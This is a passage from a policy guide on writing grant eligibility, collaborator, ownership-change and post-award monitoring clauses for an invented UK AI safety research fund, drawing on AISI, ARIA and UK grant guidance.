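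The funding department also has to limit its own control over what the host says about the work. One optional paragraph in the *Model Grant Funding Agreement* forbids the host to make any announcement or comment about the funded work without the department's written consent. The host must ask ten working days ahead, and the department can demand changes or refuse. The paragraph is about publicity, but a cautious press office could apply it to a research paper. The drafter should choose the template's milder alternative, which permits reasonable publicity, and add that research findings need no approval.

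**The researcher with no employer.** Excluding a lone researcher from the institute is obviously right, and a £400,000 testing grant would need more administration than most people could manage alone. Excluding them from the theory strand is hard to defend, because the drafter ranked access to talent first there and a lone researcher may need only a salary and somewhere to work.

### Revising the theory clause

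> Any organisation with its own legal identity, in any country, may host a theory grant unless it is a frontier developer. The host must employ the lead researcher by the time the grant starts. A person with no employer may apply alone. If we select the project, we will find an organisation to employ the applicant and host the grant. The host must publish the results free of charge and may not use the grant to support anything it sells.

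The department should sign up two or three sponsoring organisations before it invites applications, so that the promise does not depend on finding a willing university later. A sponsor would charge a fixed fee and have no say over the research question. If five of the 40 grants went to people in this position, at £80,000 each, a 10% fee would cost £40,000 in total, or 1% of the strand.

Sponsors may object to being liable for repayment, as hosts usually are, because they would be taking a financial risk on someone they have never met. The department can address this by promising to reclaim money from a sponsor only if the sponsor was careless or dishonest. The department would then bear most of the loss if a researcher misused a grant, but the loss would be limited because each grant is small and the sponsor would pay it out monthly as salary.

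### How good clauses fail

A clause can produce sensible results for five imaginary applicants and still fail once real organisations have read it. Officials can often foresee the problem.

| Failure | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A barred organisation returns as a collaborator or affiliate | The host plans to pass on most of the grant | Apply the rule to everyone the grant pays |
| A definition rests on legal form | The form asks for a registration number but not who appoints the board | Test control, income and vetoes |
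| The public wording and the guidance disagree | Several applicants ask whether they may apply | Use one text everywhere |
| No eligible host can do the work | Officials cannot name three organisations that would pass | Fund in stages, and plan another use for the money |
| The host changes owner | A merger, a new investor or sudden departures from the board | Require notice, with a right to stop and reclaim the grant |

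**Collaborators and affiliates.** Suppose a university wins a £400,000 testing grant, keeps £40,000 for administration and pays £360,000 to a subsidiary of the developer whose model it is testing. The host is independent, but 90% of the money goes to a company that could not have hosted the project. The *Model Grant Funding Agreement* gives the funder a right to inspect collaborators' records and requires a consortium to report changes in its membership. It does not require collaborators to meet the eligibility criteria, so the testing clause must include that requirement.

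A rule that covers only organizations receiving grant money misses those that help for free. A developer might lend the project two engineers and a model in return for the right to approve the paper. The fund wants the model and perhaps the engineers, so it should not ban unpaid help. It can require the host to list all such help and its terms. The ban on blocking findings then covers the developer even if it receives no money.

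Affiliates are harder to deal with, because sharing staff and a brand does not amount to control. ARIA's call for a single host allowed both. In the invented fund, a developer's affiliate with an independent board could host a theory grant, but it would fail the testing and institute clauses if it depended on its parent for money. A drafter could use subsidy law's much broader definition of control, which includes material influence over policy. That might cover the affiliate, but it might also bar the non-profit in the table from doing pure mathematics.

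**Legal form.** Small safety organisations change legal form for reasons that have little to do with their research. Luthien became a public benefit corporation partly because it had joined a start-up programme that admitted only for-profit companies. Apollo Research (2026) announced its own conversion and, more importantly, a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. A tester that sells a monitoring product has a reason to favour that product in its tests, whether or not the tester is a non-profit. The application form should therefore require applicants to state what they sell and plan to sell.

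**Conflicting documents.** The Alignment Project's website invited independent teams, but the answers AISI published on the same day in July 2025 required the lead researcher to have an employer. Two weeks later, AISI added answers from a webinar. According to one, independent researchers could apply and might get a host, depending on the case. According to another, they would "usually" get one. AISI left the original answer in place, so a researcher with no employer could find four different answers.

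AISI's intention was reasonable, and the later answers helped people whom the July version would have discouraged. But AISI published them on 13 August, the last day for questions, so anyone who noticed the contradiction had almost no time to ask about it. A fund can avoid this problem by copying the same eligibility sentence into every document and stating which document prevails. It should also accept questions for another week after any change. Before publication, someone outside the team can decide whether each of the five applicants may apply by reading only the website, while a colleague does the same with the guidance. The fund should then fix whatever caused their answers to differ.

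ARIA cancelled its £18m competition because of the speed of AI progress, so the case is weak evidence about strict rules, but it shows one way to use the money when a funder ends up without a host. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the agency moved the £18m into the programme's mathematical tools. The invented fund could likewise announce at the start that if no host for the institute has passed its inspection within 12 months, the unspent money will go to testing grants, including projects on developers' own premises.

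The department should also avoid rejecting a promising host for a manageable weakness. For grants of £100,000 or more, *Risk, Controls and Assurance* tells officials to check that an organisation has enough free reserves to pay the debts due within a year. A new non-profit may not have enough. In such cases, the guidance allows partial approval, and the funder can ask for a guarantor, reduce the grant, or pay in stages with closer monitoring.

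### When the host changes hands

In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a start-up that helps businesses find security problems in AI models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools, and that it would add the start-up's technology to its own platform for AI agents while continuing the open-source version. The purchase was not improper, but if Promptfoo had been testing OpenAI's models with a public grant, it would have lost its independence by becoming part of the company it was testing.

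The *Model Grant Funding Agreement* covers much of this. A host must tell the funder immediately if it expects or undergoes a change of control, which means a merger or acquisition, a sale of nearly all its assets, or a change in the ownership of more than half its voting shares. The funder then has three months to announce what it will do. It can stop or reclaim the grant if the host no longer meets the eligibility criteria. A host can also ask for approval before the deal, and the funder cannot later end the grant over a change it approved.

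The definition has gaps that matter for safety research. A charity has no shares to sell, so a developer could gain most of the seats on its board without obviously triggering the clause. The clause also would not cover a developer that bought 40% of a testing company or slowly became its main customer. A research team can also leave its host, as Apollo's left its non-profit sponsor. Such a move does not change who controls the sponsor, but the template does forbid a host to transfer the agreement without approval.

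American practice fills some of these gaps. NIH's *Policy Changes to SBIR and STTR Foreign Disclosure and Risk Management* (2026) covers federal research awards to small businesses. A company must report a change of ownership, legal structure or key researchers within 30 days. If the agency decides that a change of ownership or structure threatens national security, the company must repay everything it has received under the award. This is a strong deterrent, but it covers only security. The invented fund also needs to know when a host stops being independent, so it adds a condition of its own:

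> The host must tell us within ten working days if it agrees to a merger or sale, if a company gains the right to appoint a board member, or if a company with a stake in the results comes to supply more than 20% of its income. Until we reply, that company may not see unpublished results. If the host no longer meets the eligibility clause, we may stop the grant and move the unfinished work to another host. If the host hid the change, it must repay the whole grant.

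Automatic repayment would be too harsh for a host that reported the change honestly. Suppose it had already spent £250,000 of a £400,000 grant and published sound results. The public has what it paid for, and demanding the money back could bankrupt a charity whose only fault was accepting new directors. Repayment would not deter a frontier developer from buying a tester either, since £400,000 would add very little to the price. The right to move unfinished tests and data to another host protects the research better. Similarly, when a host can fix a fault, the template requires the funder to let it try before ending or reclaiming the grant.

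The department should answer faster than the template requires. A one-year grant of £400,000 pays out about £33,000 a month, so over a three-month wait the department could pay £100,000 to a host that has already lost its independence.

### Checks after the award

Hosts do not always report changes, and some will not realise that a new donor matters. According to the *Grants management function* page, the government's automated checking tool, Spotlight, can check thousands of applications in minutes, while officials need at least two hours to check each one by hand. It also alerts the funder if a host's circumstances change after an award. A change in an official register is more likely to trigger an alert than a developer's growing share of a charity's income, so the department still has to ask hosts about their funding.

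*Risk, Controls and Assurance* treats due diligence as a continuing task and expects officials to update their first assessment after the award. In the invented fund, the work rises with the size of the grant:

| Strand | Check after the award |
|---|---|
| Open theory | A one-page yearly declaration that the host still meets the clause |
| Model testing | The same declaration with figures for income, and another before the host publishes its main results |
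| Institute | Quarterly reviews, a site visit, and a fresh security inspection each year |

The quarterly reviews and the site visit follow the official guidance for grants above £5m. The guidance also suggests that the funder consider a non-executive member for the programme's board. That member could ask awkward questions officials might avoid after spending £12m on one host.

A project can change enough to fall under a different eligibility clause, even if its host stays the same. If a theory group accepts a developer's offer of an unreleased model, it needs extra security, and its work also moves into the testing strand, where its ties to that developer matter much more. The UK government's guidance on grant agreements requires the funder to justify a change like this and write it into a revised or replacement agreement. Before signing, officials should apply the testing clause as if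 the group were a new applicant. If the group fails, another host can run the experiment.
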